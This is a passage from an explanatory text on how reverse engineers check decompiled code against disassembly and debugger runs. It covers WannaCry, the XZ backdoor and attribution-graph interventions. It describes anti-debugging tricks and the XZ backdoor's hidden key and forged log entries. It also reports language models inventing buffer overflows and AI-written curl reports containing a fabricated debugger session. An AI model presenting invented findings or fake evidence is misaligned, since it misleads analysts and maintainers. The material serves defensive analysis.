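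If an analyst tested a length of 20, the program would copy the packet, as the pseudo-code predicts, and a length of 100 would seem to confirm the upper limit. Neither result would show whether the length is signed, because the two readings differ only when its top bit is 1. Half of all 32-bit values have that bit set, but almost no normal packets have such a length, so the analyst has to work out where the readings disagree and test there.

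Pausing one instruction earlier, at `cmp`, and setting `esi` to 0xFFFFFFF0 by hand is quicker than building a packet, but it shows only what the jump does with that value. Earlier code might stop any real packet from supplying it.

Width errors are similar. C normally widens small integers to 32 bits before doing arithmetic, so adding the 8-bit values 200 and 100 gives 300, unless the program cuts the result back to 8 bits, which leaves 44. Pseudo-code with a missing cast can give 300 where the original program gives 44. Tests that use only small numbers won't catch this, but the register name in the disassembly usually shows the width (`al` is 8 bits and `eax` is 32).

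Decompiler developers look for such errors with differential fuzzing, which runs two versions of a program on many generated inputs and compares the results. *dewolf* (2022) reports that this exposed several cast and type-recovery bugs in the dewolf decompiler that its developers would otherwise have missed.

Analysts can't easily do the same with a whole program, because pseudo-code often won't compile. *A Memorization Floor for LLM Refinement of Decompiled Code* cites a 2024 study by Cao and colleagues in which 30 to 50% of Hex-Rays output recompiled, against under 6% for other decompilers. Liu and colleagues let language models repair the code for up to 50 rounds, but their best pairing of decompiler and model reproduced the original program's printed output exactly in only 1.2% of cases. Repairing the code by hand may be worth the effort for one short function.

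### Surplus and missing arguments

A call instruction doesn't list the call's arguments. On 64-bit Linux, the calling function puts the first six integer or pointer arguments into agreed registers, and the decompiler has to infer how many of those registers hold arguments. A value left over from an earlier calculation can look just like an argument, which may be why angr added so many. The pseudo-code can also show too few arguments in calls to functions such as `printf`, which accept a varying number.

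The called function's code is better evidence of a surplus argument than a breakpoint at the call. If, on every path, the function overwrites the supposed argument's register before reading it, the value was never an argument. A breakpoint will always show some value in that register, which an analyst may take as confirmation that the argument is real. Changing the register just before the call and watching for a difference also helps, although seeing no difference may only mean that the function ignores the argument on the path that ran.

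Sometimes a decompiled call has the right number of arguments but a wrong value. Dramko and colleagues noticed that retdec tended to replace text strings with the constant 0. In malware, such a string could be the address of the attacker's server. A breakpoint at the call works well here because the register contains a pointer to the string.

Older 32-bit programs often pass arguments on the stack, an area of memory that the program addresses by offset. *Using a Decompiler for Real-World Source Recovery* (Van Emmerik and Waddington, 2004) describes a stack error that began in the disassembler, IDA Pro, during work to recover the core algorithm of a speech-analysis program. Some of the program's functions removed their own arguments from the stack before returning. When the program called such a function through a pointer, IDA Pro often couldn't tell how many bytes the function had removed,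 and every stack offset after that call was wrong. As a result, an instruction that used one variable could appear to use another.

IDA detected at the end of the calling function that the stack didn't balance, and Van Emmerik and Waddington traced each imbalance to its source and entered the correction by hand. A debugger shows directly how much the call changed the stack pointer, which is the number IDA was missing.

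### Exception handlers and computed jumps

When a C++ program throws an exception, a runtime library looks up the right handler in tables stored in the binary and transfers control there. No jump in the function leads to the handler, and C has no syntax for exceptions, so a decompiler that produces C-like text may omit the handler and show only the function's normal path. Malware authors can exploit this by placing important code in a handler and causing the exception on purpose.

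The handler's instructions remain in the binary, but the disassembler may not connect them to anything. Pang and colleagues found, for example, that Ghidra treated any stored reference to code as pointing to the start of a function. This filters out some false references but also misses thousands of real ones that point into the middle of functions, including pointers to exception handlers. An analyst can use the exception tables to look for the handler. Running the program exposes it only if the exception occurs. A debugger normally intercepts the exception first, so the analyst has to pass it on to the program.

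Indirect jumps leave gaps for a similar reason. An ordinary jump contains its destination, but an indirect jump takes it from a register or from memory while the program runs. Compilers often use one to implement a `switch` statement, where the program uses a number to pick an address from a table and jumps there. *Statistical Analysis of Executability and Program Equivalence in Decompilation* (2026) notes that static analysis alone may therefore produce an incomplete map of the program's paths.

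The tools use rules of thumb to find jump tables. In the versions Pang and colleagues studied, radare2 discarded any table whose index could exceed 512, and Ghidra's limit was 1,024. When Ghidra couldn't resolve a table, it treated the jump as a call through a pointer, so its pseudo-code would contain a call to an unknown function where the programmer had written a list of cases. If malware uses the `switch` to carry out its operator's commands, those cases are what the analyst most wants to read.

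A breakpoint on the jump shows its destination only for the command that arrived in that run. After ten runs with different commands, the analyst may know ten destinations and still not know whether there is an eleventh. The disassembly gives the complete list if the analyst can find both the table and the check that limits its index.

Some decompilers combine the two kinds of evidence. Abusabha and Hwang describe an early system by Cifuentes and colleagues that ran the program to find the targets of indirect jumps and to separate code from data. A later system, Revenge, lets an analyst decompile malware piece by piece while stepping through it in a debugger.

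### Asking a second decompiler

Running a second decompiler is an easy way to find passages that need one of these checks. Harrand, Soto-Valero and colleagues (2020), in *Java Decompiler Diversity and its Application to Meta-decompilation*, compared eight Java decompilers by recompiling their output and running the original projects' tests on it. The best decompiler produced code that compiled for 84% of classes (Java's units of code) and passed the tests for 78%. The researchers call output that compiles but behaves differently from the original "deceptive decompilation". The eight decompilers succeeded on different sets of classes, so one could often correctly decompile a class that another got wrong.

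Compiled Java retains much more of the source than machine code does, so the percentages don't carry over to the binaries that malware analysts usually study, but decompilers for those binaries probably disagree with each other too. In the example from Liu and colleagues, an analyst who compared angr's output with Ghidra's would have seen that one used unsigned integers and the other signed ones. The analyst would still have needed the disassembly to find out which was right, and might well have guessed wrong without it, because the incorrect version was tidier.

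Agreement between two decompilers is weaker evidence. Pang and colleagues point out that tools share many rules of thumb, so they can make the same mistake.

### Can the disassembly be wrong?

In ordinary programs, disassembly is almost never wrong about individual instructions, but it is much less reliable for whole listings, although friends of one analyst in the Votipka study told him that it can't be wrong.

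Instructions for Intel-style processors vary from 1 to 15 bytes in length, and nothing in the file marks where each begins. Disassemblers use two main methods to find these starting points. A linear sweep decodes one instruction after another from the start of a code region, so it covers everything but may decode data as code. Recursive descent starts where the program starts and follows its jumps and calls, which avoids most data but can miss code reached only through an indirect jump or call. Pang and colleagues found that recursive descent alone missed 49.35% of the code on average, so the tools fill the gaps with guesswork, for instance by searching for byte patterns that often begin a function.

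They measured the results on 3,788 Linux and Windows binaries that they had compiled themselves, which gave them the correct answers. If $D$ is the set of instructions in the disassembly and $O$ is the true set, then

$$\text{precision} = \frac{|D \cap O|}{|D|}, \qquad \text{recall} = \frac{|D \cap O|}{|O|}$$

Precision is the share of listed instructions that are real, and recall is the share of real instructions that the listing contains. These are the figures for Linux binaries at a common optimisation level, O2:

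| Disassembler | Average precision | Lowest precision in any binary | Average recall | Lowest recall in any binary |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| objdump (linear sweep) | 99.94% | 84.76% | 99.94% | 99.56% |
| IDA Pro | 99.99% | 99.76% | 99.95% | 98.15% |
| Ghidra | 99.99% | 99.68% | 94.90% | 51.31% |
| radare2 | 99.99% | 99.29% | 78.80% | 8.55% |

An instruction in the listing is almost certainly real, but the listing can omit code. Ghidra missed nearly half of the instructions in one binary. IDA did better, but its average recall fell to 94.61% for binaries optimised for size, with a low of 57.31%. The tools date from 2018 to 2020, and newer versions may well score higher.

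The disassembly is therefore excellent evidence about an instruction it contains, such as the `jge` in the constructed example. It is weaker evidence that something doesn't exist, such as another function that calls the one under study. *Evaluating Disassembly Errors With Only Binaries* (Wijayadi, Yap and colleagues, 2025) describes how a disassembler could miss the one call that leads to a sensitive function, causing a security tool to report wrongly that a module can never reach that function.

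Their own tool, TraceBin, uses execution to catch disassembly errors. Any instruction that ran belongs to $O$, so if it is missing from $D$, the listing is certainly wrong. The method needs no source code and raises no false alarms, but it can't check code that didn't run. They used it to find errors in many kinds of programs, including closed-source ones, and built demonstration programs in which a disassembly error hid a planted vulnerability.

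Instructions can even overlap, as in the standard example `EB FF C0`. `EB FF` is a jump that lands one byte after its own start, on `FF`. The processor then reads `FF C0`, which adds 1 to the register `eax`. The byte `FF` therefore belongs to two instructions, and both run. A listing that assigns each byte to one instruction can't show this correctly, but stepping through the code in a debugger shows both instructions in order.

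The translation of a single instruction can also be wrong. In 2004, Van Emmerik and Waddington found that several disassemblers still gave incorrect results for some floating-point instructions, and that early Intel manuals also described some of them incorrectly. In the worst cases, they wrote a small test program and stepped through it in a debugger to see what the processor did.

Pang and colleagues left out obfuscated programs, and Wijayadi and colleagues mostly left out malware, because malware writers can make disassembly arbitrarily difficult. Packing is the simplest example. *Disa* (2025), which presents a machine-learning disassembler, describes two sets of obfuscated Windows programs. In one set, over half of the instructions that ran came from an encrypted or compressed section of the file, which a static disassembler can't read. In the other, over 98% did. Even if a disassembler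 lists the unpacking code in such a file perfectly, the analyst may learn almost nothing about what the program does. Analysts usually let the program unpack itself and copy the result from memory, so even the disassembly depends on a successful run.

### What a run can't settle

A debugger trace avoids these problems, but it covers only the path taken, and a function with 20 independent two-way branches has more than a million possible paths.

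Malware can make this worse by behaving differently when it detects a debugger or sandbox. Windows programs can call `IsDebuggerPresent`, which reports whether a debugger is attached. A program can also read the clock before and after a few instructions, because stepping through them by hand takes far longer than running them. A debugger usually sets a breakpoint by overwriting the first byte of an instruction, so a program can detect the change by computing a checksum of its own code. Sandboxes often have other detectable signs, such as very little memory or a mouse that never moves.

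If a sample detects the debugger and exits, the trace is accurate but doesn't show what happens on a victim's computer. An analyst who reads a file-encrypting function in the pseudo-code but never sees it run might conclude that the decompiler made a mistake.

Analysts can force a branch by pausing the program and changing a flag or the address of the next instruction. This shows what the hidden code does, but in a state that the program might never reach by itself. If the skipped code was also supposed to prepare a decryption key, the program may crash or produce nonsense, which isn't evidence of how the original behaves.

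Patching the debugger check, as in the Votipka study, is more convenient because it works on every run, but a program that checksums itself may detect the patch. Hardware breakpoints avoid this problem because the processor stores them in special registers and the code stays unchanged, though a program can look for these breakpoints too.

An analyst can run the sample in a second environment without modifying it, as one of Yong Wong's participants did when he moved from a virtual machine to a physical computer. If the two runs differ, comparing their traces can show where they diverge, which is often close to the check that caused the difference. If the runs look the same, the sample may be harmless in both environments, or it may have detected both.

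None of this helps if the malware computes its decryption key from something found only on the intended victim's computer, such as a particular file name. Forcing the branch doesn't supply the key, and the code is still encrypted in the disassembly. The analyst can only report that the encrypted code's behaviour is unknown.

| Error | Disassembly | Debugger trace | When it gets through |
|---|---|---|---|
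| Code dropped after a call | Shows the instructions, or unexplained bytes in their place | Shows execution coming back from the call | The analyst reads only pseudo-code and no run makes the call |
| Wrong sign or width | Shows it in the type of jump or the register name | Shows it only for values on which the readings differ | Tests use ordinary values |
| Surplus or missing argument | Shows which registers the called function reads | Can mislead at the call, but helps inside the function | The analyst looks only at the call |
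| Omitted exception handler | Usually contains the code, perhaps with nothing leading to it | Shows it if the exception occurs | Every run is a normal one |
| Unresolved indirect jump | Shows the jump, and all targets if the analyst finds the table | Shows one target each time | The analyst can't find the table and some cases never run |
| Data decoded as code, or overlapping instructions | Contains the error | Shows the instructions that ran | No run reaches that code |
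| Packed code | Shows little beyond the unpacking code | Shows the code once it has unpacked | The sample detects the debugger or lacks its key |

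## What happens when the check comes late or is left out?

Analysts sometimes have to act before anyone has read a program's code properly. On Friday 12 May 2017, ransomware called WannaCry was encrypting files on computers around the world and demanding payment to unlock them. Marcus Hutchins, a security researcher who blogs as MalwareTech, registered a web domain that the malware had tried to contact, but did not learn what effect this had until that evening. He described the events the next day in *How to Accidentally Stop a Global Cyber Attacks* (2017).

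### Two readings of the WannaCry domain

Hutchins got a sample that afternoon and ran it in a test environment, where it looked up an unregistered domain. He registered the domain at once. He had registered several thousand others in the past year, because malware often receives commands from a domain, and whoever owns it can see which infected computers connect. Virus Bulletin's *The WannaCry kill switch wasn't inserted to make someone a hero* (2017) describes this practice as so common that someone was bound to register the domain. Hutchins usually reverse engineered the code last.

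The new domain took a while to become reachable. In the meantime, Hutchins ran the sample again, and it encrypted his dummy files. An analyst at Talos, Cisco's security research group, then asked for a copy and couldn't get it to do anything. The file was identical, so something outside it had probably changed, but Hutchins was busy keeping his servers from overloading and didn't follow this up.

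At about 6:23 pm Hutchins asked an employee to look at the code and find out whether the malware would switch to other domains later. About five minutes later the employee told him that registering the domain had triggered the encryption. If that was true, Hutchins had helped encrypt the victims' files. But Darien Huss, a researcher at the security company Proofpoint, had just posted on Twitter that the malware failed to run now that the domain existed.

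Hutchins tested this with two runs. In the first, the test computer could reach the domain, and nothing happened. He then changed a setting on the computer so that the connection would fail and ran the sample again, and this time it encrypted his files. He had changed nothing else, so this was strong evidence that Huss was right. Hutchins still read the code himself afterwards to make sure.

The code tries to connect to the domain. If the connection succeeds, the malware exits, and if it fails, the malware encrypts the computer's files. An analyst who mixes up the two branches will conclude that a successful connection triggers the encryption. Hutchins doesn't explain how his employee went wrong, and nothing in his account suggests that a decompiler caused the error. He says that he couldn't work out the answer from Huss's screenshot of the code at first, because he didn't know what the calling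 function did with the result.

Hutchins registered the domain before he knew which way the branch went, and he was lucky that the late check led only to a short panic. If the employee had been right, the damage would already have happened. Acting on the wrong reading could also have caused harm, because WannaCry would have started working again on newly infected computers if Hutchins had taken the domain down.

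The runs showed what the domain did, but not why the malware's developers had included the check. One theory was that they wanted a kill switch in case something went wrong. Hutchins thought it was a badly designed defence against analysis. Some sandboxes answer every lookup with their own address, so malware that gets an answer for a nonexistent domain can infer that someone is studying it. He pointed to an earlier trojan, Necurs, that looks up five random domains and exits if they all return the same address. Under either theory, the malware would behave the same way in both runs.

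If Hutchins was right about the purpose, the defence could have misled analysts who ran WannaCry only in a sandbox of that kind. They would have seen it exit and might have called it harmless. He warned that his domain stopped only this sample, since the attackers could remove the check and release the malware again.

### What the XZ backdoor did

XZ Utils is a set of compression tools found on many Linux systems and built around a library called liblzma. Two releases in early 2024 contained a backdoor. Andres Freund, a software developer, noticed that logins over SSH, the usual way to log in to a remote Linux machine, were taking about 0.8 seconds instead of 0.3. He traced the delay to liblzma and made the discovery public on 29 March in *backdoor in upstream xz/liblzma leading to ssh server compromise* (Freund, 2024).

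Freund wrote that he was neither a security researcher nor a reverse engineer, and he relied mainly on watching the program run. He recorded the branches the processor took with the backdoor active and with it inactive, found where the two recordings diverged, and used a debugger to set breakpoints just before that point. The backdoor stayed inactive if certain debugging settings were on or if the SSH server wasn't in its usual place on the disk, and it seemed to detect some debuggers.

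Freund's trace showed that the backdoor had redirected a function called `RSA_public_decrypt`. Despite its name, this function verifies a signature during some SSH logins. The trace couldn't show what the attacker gained, because he had recorded an ordinary login and the attacker's would presumably look different. He said he hadn't yet analysed what the code checked for. Since it ran before the login was complete, he thought it likely to allow "some form of access or other form of remote code execution".

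Official warnings were more specific. Red Hat's *urgent security alert fedora 41 and rawhide users* said the interference could let an attacker break the SSH server's authentication and get into the whole system. CSA Singapore's *Critical Vulnerability in XZ Utils*, a government alert that links to Red Hat's, said an attacker could bypass authentication. Both kept the word "could", but neither mentioned Freund's other possibility, that the attacker might run code without logging in.

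The day after Freund's report, Patrakov (2024), in *Re*, sent a different reading to the same mailing list. It was a preliminary analysis by Filippo Valsorda, a cryptography specialist who was watching others reverse engineer the binary. The backdoor extracted a hidden message from a key that the attacker presented, checked its signature against a fixed public key, and passed the contents to `system()`, a standard function that runs a command. Valsorda concluded that this was remote code execution, not an authentication bypass.

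Analysts reached that conclusion by reading the binary, and it was difficult to confirm by running the backdoor. A public key can verify a signature but can't produce one, so only someone with the attacker's private key could send a message that the backdoor would accept. When the signature was wrong, the SSH server behaved normally, so an analyst could have tried any number of test logins without learning anything about the hidden command.

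Researchers solved this by modifying a copy of liblzma to use a public key whose private key they held. They then sent a signed command to a test server running that copy, and the server executed it. hdm (2024), in *social @ 2024-04-01*, was already recommending the published tool, xzbot, three days after Freund's report.

This was a better test than forcing a branch in a debugger, because the signature check ran and passed, as it would have for the attacker, and the backdoor then ran the command without further help. But the test couldn't confirm how the original recovered the attacker's key, because the researchers had replaced that key with their own in the modified copy.

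Analysts at the security company Kaspersky looked into that separately. Securelist's *XZ backdoor* reports that, at first, the backdoor's authors seemed to have generated a public key before the private one, which should be impossible for this type of key. The analysts searched the source code of various cryptographic libraries for an explanation and found none. When they studied the backdoor's code more closely, they found that its authors had generated the key in the normal way and hidden it among the program's own instructions.

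The backdoor rebuilds the key by scanning 456 instructions that copy one register to another, each of which stands for one bit. Some of these instructions can take two forms in the binary, with different bytes but the same effect, and a disassembler prints both as the same line of text. The disassembly can therefore be correct in every line and still not show the key. Pseudo-code would not show it either, since both forms do the same thing. The analysts recovered the key by recreating the whole procedure.

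### A correction that went too far

Valsorda's claim that the backdoor was "not auth bypass" was also wrong. On 6 April, another researcher reported using a different signed message to log in to a test system with any password. Securelist later listed four commands in the backdoor. Two prepare the server to accept logins without valid credentials, one runs a system command, and one ends the session.

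The key substitution had confirmed that a signed message could make the server run a command, but it had not ruled out other capabilities in the backdoor. Red Hat and CSA Singapore had been right that an attacker could bypass authentication, although neither Freund's trace nor the first reading of the binary had established it. Valsorda had labelled his analysis preliminary, but people can easily drop that label when they repeat a claim as short as "it's RCE, not auth bypass".

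The delay probably did little harm, because the advice was to replace the affected versions whatever the backdoor did. The exact mechanism mattered more for finding compromised servers. Valsorda pointed out that nobody could write a reliable network scanner for the backdoor, because a server with the backdoor would respond normally to anyone without the attacker's key.

A server's logs might also have misled an investigator. Securelist found that the backdoor could intercept log messages and replace a record of a successful login with one of a failed attempt, so an administrator searching for unfamiliar logins might have seen only failed ones.

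WannaCry and XZ are unusual because so many people were looking at them. Hutchins found a contradicting opinion within minutes, and several groups publicly analyzed the XZ backdoor. An ordinary malware sample is unlikely to get a second opinion, and if nobody notices that an analyst misread it, nobody writes about the mistake. These two cases show how a test can overturn or narrow a reading, but not how often wrong readings go uncorrected.

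### When a language model reads the code

Many analysts now ask a language model what decompiled code does, so they may be reading a summary of the decompiler's reconstruction. A study by EURECOM, Arizona State University and the University of Padua surveyed 153 people who had used language models for reverse engineering. About a third used them often or always. The most common use was summarising functions, and 59% mainly gave the model decompiled code, while 28% mainly gave it machine code. If the decompiler has declared a signed length as unsigned, a model given only the decompiled code is unlikely to detect the error.

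The researchers also watched 24 novices and 24 experts work on two practice programs, a small server and an encrypted file manager. Each program had 26 functions and a little over 400 lines of code, and participants had to explain how someone could read a protected file. Every participant had a model's help on one program, chosen at random, and none on the other. Two researchers scored the written explanations out of 8 and divided each score by the time taken to get a rate of understanding in points per minute.

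| | With a model | Without a model |
|---|---|---|
| Novices' rate of understanding | 0.07 | 0.04 |
| Names, types and comments recovered by experts (average) | 84 | 54 |
| Names, types and comments recovered by novices (average) | 67 | 41 |
| Write-ups with at least one misunderstanding | 10 | 10 |
| Write-ups describing something that didn't exist | 3 | 0 |

The novices' rate rose by about 98% before rounding, which brought them level with the experts. The experts' rate hardly changed. With a model, they analyzed standard algorithms such as Base64 decoding much faster, but took far longer on two custom functions the researchers had written.

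This pattern makes sense if the models mostly recognised code they had seen before. They correctly named 85% of the functions that implemented known algorithms, against 66% for people. (The paper calls this difference statistically significant but prints a p-value of 0.4, perhaps a misprint for 0.04.) On the other functions, the models scored 57% and people 65%, a difference that could easily be due to chance.

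The extra names and comments weren't obviously useful. Participants who wrote more of them by hand tended to understand the program better, but the number written by a model had no such relationship with understanding. The researchers suggest that naming a function forces an analyst to commit to a hypothesis about it, and that a model's suggestion lets the analyst skip this step. It's also possible that people who already understood the program found more things to name.

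### Three vulnerabilities that didn't exist

All three invented findings in the EURECOM study were buffer overflows in the practice server, places where the program would supposedly write past the end of a block of memory. Each time, a participant had asked the model to look for vulnerabilities, and the model had suggested one that wasn't there. The server's real weakness was an encryption key that an attacker could guess because the program generated it from the time.

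The participants got their suggestions in three different functions. Each spent at least 231% more time than average on the function concerned, so they hadn't just copied the answer without looking, but the extra reading didn't prevent the error. If about half of the 48 participants had a model for this program, roughly one in eight of their write-ups contained an invented vulnerability.

Other people did catch false claims. One expert rejected a suggestion that the program used memory after releasing it. Five participants criticised the vulnerability feature, more than criticised any other feature. But the published counts include only false claims that reached a write-up, not those that people rejected earlier, so we can't tell what proportion they caught.

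The experiment also left out the most obvious check, which was running the programs. Participants had IDA Pro but no debugger, and the researchers removed one person's data because he had run a program to solve it. A claimed overflow is fairly easy to test by running the code, since a long enough input should overwrite particular memory. Even without running it, participants could have used the disassembly to compare the size of the buffer with the amount the program copied into it.

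The same number of write-ups contained a misunderstanding with and without a model, so the study doesn't show that models made people less accurate overall. Participants used models from 2024, such as GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet, and newer ones may well invent fewer vulnerabilities. The study does show fairly clearly that an analyst who never runs the program can still believe a specific, plausible but wrong suggestion after a long second look.

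### Rebuilding source code and returning to the binary

By 2026, some models were doing much more of the work themselves. Anthropic's *mythos preview*, published in April of that year, reports that Claude Mythos Preview could reverse engineer closed-source software and find ways to exploit it. It also says that over 99% of the vulnerabilities the model had found, in all kinds of software, were still unpatched, so Anthropic wouldn't disclose their details and outsiders can check little of this.

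The method apparently included a check against the original binary. A newsletter article by bradfordstanleycfa, in *The Zero-Day Machine*, reports secondhand that the model reconstructed plausible source code from a binary, looked for vulnerabilities in the reconstruction, and validated them against the original. Penligent, a security vendor, says, more cautiously, that the model analysed the rebuilt code together with the binary.

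Those two descriptions could refer to different checks. A model might read the rebuilt source next to the disassembly, which would catch a wrong type or a missing branch if it compared the right lines. Or it might run the original program with an input that should trigger the flaw. Running the original is the stronger test for most purposes, because a mistake in the rebuilt source can't make the real server crash.

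According to the newsletter, Anthropic's findings in closed-source programs included remote attacks that make servers unavailable and chains of flaws that give a user more control over a desktop operating system. If these attacks worked on the real products, the flaws were in the original programs, but the findings would still cover only the cases where the reconstruction led to a real flaw. Judging the reconstruction would also require knowing how many apparent flaws in the rebuilt source did not exist in the binary, and how many real ones the rebuilt source hid.

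Errors in rebuilt source are particularly dangerous when the code looks plausible. A conventional decompiler tends to produce awkward code where its analysis is uncertain, which the analyst can take as a warning. A language model is trained on code that people wrote, so it might add a length check that programmers normally include, even if the binary doesn't have one.

### Reports that nobody had tested

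The best record of what happens when people skip the check comes from curl, an open-source data transfer tool with many billions of installations. Its maintainers receive vulnerability reports from strangers. The source code is public, so the mistakes in these reports don't come from decompilers, but as with decompiled code, the maintainers have to check whether a described flaw exists in the program.

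From April 2019 to January 2026, curl paid rewards for reports of security vulnerabilities. *Vývojáři jsou zahlcení*, an article on the Czech technology site Root.cz, gives figures from Daniel Stenberg, curl's lead maintainer. The programme confirmed 87 vulnerabilities in that time. Until about 2024, more than 15% of reports proved to be real vulnerabilities, but in 2025 the share fell below 5%. Around a fifth of all reports that year were obviously false and written by AI. Even if some of the other reports were bad AI reports that were harder to recognise, such reports may explain only part of the fall.

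*High volume AI vulnerability reports* (Stenberg, 2026) examines a false vulnerability report that named a function that didn't exist in curl and described a crash that didn't happen. The report also included an invented debugger session showing the contents of the processor's registers. A debugger trace is good evidence only if someone ran the program, and a reader can't tell that from the text. The curl team could search their source code for the missing function, but a similar report about a binary without function names would be harder to dismiss.

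In January 2026 the team received seven reports within sixteen hours. Some described real bugs but none a vulnerability, and checking them took a long time. Stenberg ended the rewards at the end of the month to remove the incentive for poorly researched reports. ITPro's *A torrent of AI slop submissions forced an open source project* (2026) quotes his rule that people should never report a bug unless they understand it and can reproduce it.

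The reports then improved surprisingly quickly. By April, Elektroniktidningen's *New problem* was quoting Stenberg as saying that the worthless reports had stopped and the team was getting more and more good ones, nearly all made with the help of AI. He attributed this mainly to better tools. In October, Stenberg's *ignore the slop* (2026) called AI-assisted reports typically accurate but far too wordy. The curl example is therefore out of date as evidence that most AI-written vulnerability reports are invented.

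Accurate reports still take time to check. In *Daniel's week* for 24 October 2026, Stenberg mentions about ten new reports a day and thirteen confirmed vulnerabilities waiting for publication. In slides from the same month, he says that each report takes hours to days of work, and that AI is great at finding bugs but still weak at understanding security context. A report may describe a real bug but wrongly call it a vulnerability.

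Some systems now do part of the checking before they report anything. Anthropic's OSS Scanner looks for vulnerabilities in open-source projects that have signed up for it. *curl on OSS-Scanner* (Stenberg, 2026) describes the scanner's first message to the curl team, on 5 November, which listed 45 claimed vulnerabilities. The scanner's own analysis rated one as medium severity and the other 44 as low. The findings came with reproducers, which are inputs or small programs meant to trigger the fault, and many included a suggested fix.

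A reproducer is much more useful than a pasted debugger session, because the maintainers can run it on their own copy of curl. If the crash doesn't occur, they can reject the claim or ask for a better test. If it does, the fault is real, at least under the conditions the reproducer sets up, but they still have to decide whether an attacker could create those conditions. For example, a small test program might crash curl's library by passing it a value that no real application would pass.

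## How is a claim from an attribution graph tested on the original model?

Interpretability researchers can examine the original network more easily than most malware analysts can examine the original program. They can run the network on the same prompt as often as they like, read every internal value and change any of them partway through a run. The difficulty is deciding what to change, because no part of the network is labeled "Texas" or "say a sport". Researchers have to translate a claim about features into a change to numbers that the network computes.

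Ameisen and colleagues start with a claim from the graph, for example that features active on "Digital" lead to the output "DAG" through "say D_" features. They group the relevant features, predict which other features and outputs will change, and choose how large a change to make and in which layers. Then they run the original network with the change in place and compare the results with the prediction.

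### Turning a claim into a prediction

An edge in the graph is a claim about two features, but researchers usually test whole supernodes, because one feature often performs only a small part of a computation. Depending on the claim, features can share a supernode if they are active in similar contexts, promote similar tokens or have similar edges. Ameisen and colleagues also want the features in a supernode to promote one another and to affect later features in the same direction. Otherwise, changing their activations together could both raise and lower the same later feature.

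Researchers tried to group features automatically by clustering them, but no automatic method covered all the groupings they needed. *Automated Attribution Graph Interpretation via Probe Prompting* (2025) proposes another clustering technique to reduce the manual work.

Grouping by hand gives researchers some freedom to fit the groups to the result they hope for. In *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, the companion paper to *Circuit Tracing*, Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues (2025) say they fixed their labels and groupings before measuring the effects of any intervention. This is a sensible precaution, but outsiders cannot verify that they took it because Claude 3.5 Haiku's weights are private.

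A useful prediction also covers what should stay the same. Almost any large disturbance will make the right answer less likely, so a drop in the output alone is weak evidence about the mechanism. In the acronym example, suppressing the features for each word reduced the features for that word's first letter. Suppressing either "Digital" or "Analytics" also reduced the "say DA_" group, as expected if the group needs both letters.

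Lindsey and colleagues report each supernode's total activation after the intervention as a fraction of its original value, along with the new output probabilities. They consider the effects on output the most important evidence, because outputs are simple to interpret and don't depend on the transcoder's features.

### How large a change, and in which layers?

To suppress a feature, Ameisen and colleagues usually set its activation to the negative of its original value, which they call steering with a factor of −1. A feature with activation 4 is set to −4, which changes its contribution by twice as much as setting it to zero would.

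The researchers use negative factors because setting features to zero often changes the output too little to measure. They suspect that even a correctly identified group of features captures only part of the mechanism, so they overcompensate. They describe their choice of factors as ad hoc. In the acronym example, the "say _A" group contains one feature, compared with six in "say D_". Suppressing "say _A" with a factor of −1 had only a minor effect on the output, but a factor of −5 had a noticeable one.

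JumpReLU never produces a negative activation, so setting one may make the network behave differently than it would if the feature were absent.

Researchers also have to choose a range of layers to change. An edge in the graph adds up what a CLT feature writes at several layers, so changing one layer would test only part of the edge. For the acronym supernodes, Ameisen and colleagues tried ending the range at different layers and used whichever suppressed the output most.

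### Constrained patching

The method they use for most tests is constrained patching. They first run the original network on the prompt without any change and record its MLP outputs and attention patterns. Then they calculate what each MLP output in the chosen range would be if only the selected feature's contribution changed. For a feature $s$ with activation $a_s$, read at layer $\ell_s$, and a steering factor $M$, the new output at layer $\ell$ is

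$$\tilde y^{\ell} = y^{\ell} + (M-1)\,a_s\,W_{\mathrm{dec},s}^{\ell_s\to\ell}$$

Here $y^\ell$ is the MLP output from the undisturbed run, and the last term is the change in the feature's contribution to that output. For a supernode, this term is the sum of the changes for all its members. With $M=1$ nothing changes, with $M=0$ the feature's contribution disappears, and with $M=-1$ it reverses.

The researchers run the network again with the MLP outputs in the range of layers held at these values. After the last layer in the range, the original MLP blocks compute their outputs as usual from the altered residual stream. The later layers' response therefore comes from the original network, even though the transcoder determines what the researchers change.

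Adding the change at each layer during an ordinary run would be simpler, but it could count the feature's effect twice. Suppose a feature accounts for an output of 2 at layer 2 and 3 at layer 3. In the original network, the layer 3 block simply multiplies what layer 2 wrote by 1.5, so its 3 exists only because of the earlier 2. A researcher wants to remove the feature from both layers:

| Method | Layer 2 output | Layer 3 output | Total |
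|---|---|---|---|
| No intervention | 2 | 3 | 5 |
| Subtract at each layer during the run | 2 − 2 = 0 | 0 − 3 = −3 | −3 |
| Constrained patching | 2 − 2 = 0 | 3 − 3 = 0 | 0 |

With the simpler method, the layer 3 block has already lost its input and writes 0, so subtracting another 3 removes the effect twice. Constrained patching subtracts from the 3 that the block wrote in the undisturbed run, so it removes the effect once. Ameisen and colleagues warn that double counting could become quite significant across many layers.

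Fixing these outputs limits the test because it blocks indirect effects inside the range. If the range is layers 1 to 5, the change can alter a feature that reads at layer 3. In an ordinary run, that feature might then alter the MLP outputs at layers 4 and 5, but here the researchers have already fixed them. If they fixed every MLP output in the network, they would learn nothing about how the MLP blocks respond. Even with a shorter range, measuring the effect on a feature that reads inside it mostly repeats the graph's own calculations.

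The range of layers in which researchers suppress a feature has to end before the steps they want to test. In the acronym graph, "Analytics" affects the output mainly through "say _A", "say DA_" and "say DAG" features, which are at layer 13 or later. Ameisen and colleagues predicted that as they extended the range, the effect of suppressing "Analytics" would level off before layer 13, then shrink as the range began to cover those features. To test this, they kept the start at layer 1 and moved the end layer through the network.

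### Why attention stays fixed

Constrained patching also keeps every attention pattern at its value from the unpatched run. The heads still carry altered information between positions, but how strongly they attend to each position doesn't change.

The test holds attention patterns fixed because the graph's edges were drawn with those patterns. If suppressing some features made an attention head attend to a different word, and this changed the output, the change would have come through a route that no edge in the graph represents. It would therefore neither support nor contradict the claim being tested.

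With attention frozen, the test runs on a slightly modified version of the original model, like the malware sample whose debugger check an analyst had patched out. The same intervention might give a different result if attention could change. A researcher could run both versions and compare them, but only the frozen one tests the edges shown in the graph.

### Iterative patching and its errors

Iterative patching is an alternative that includes knock-on effects inside the range. After changing a feature, researchers recompute the features at each following layer up to the end of the range, then put the resulting residual stream back into the original network.

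Iterative patching seems more complete, but it uses the transcoder to compute what the original MLP blocks would have computed. Ameisen and colleagues write that the method accounts for all the effects of an intervention "at least according to the replacement model". If the replacement model has learned the wrong response to a changed input, the test includes that error.

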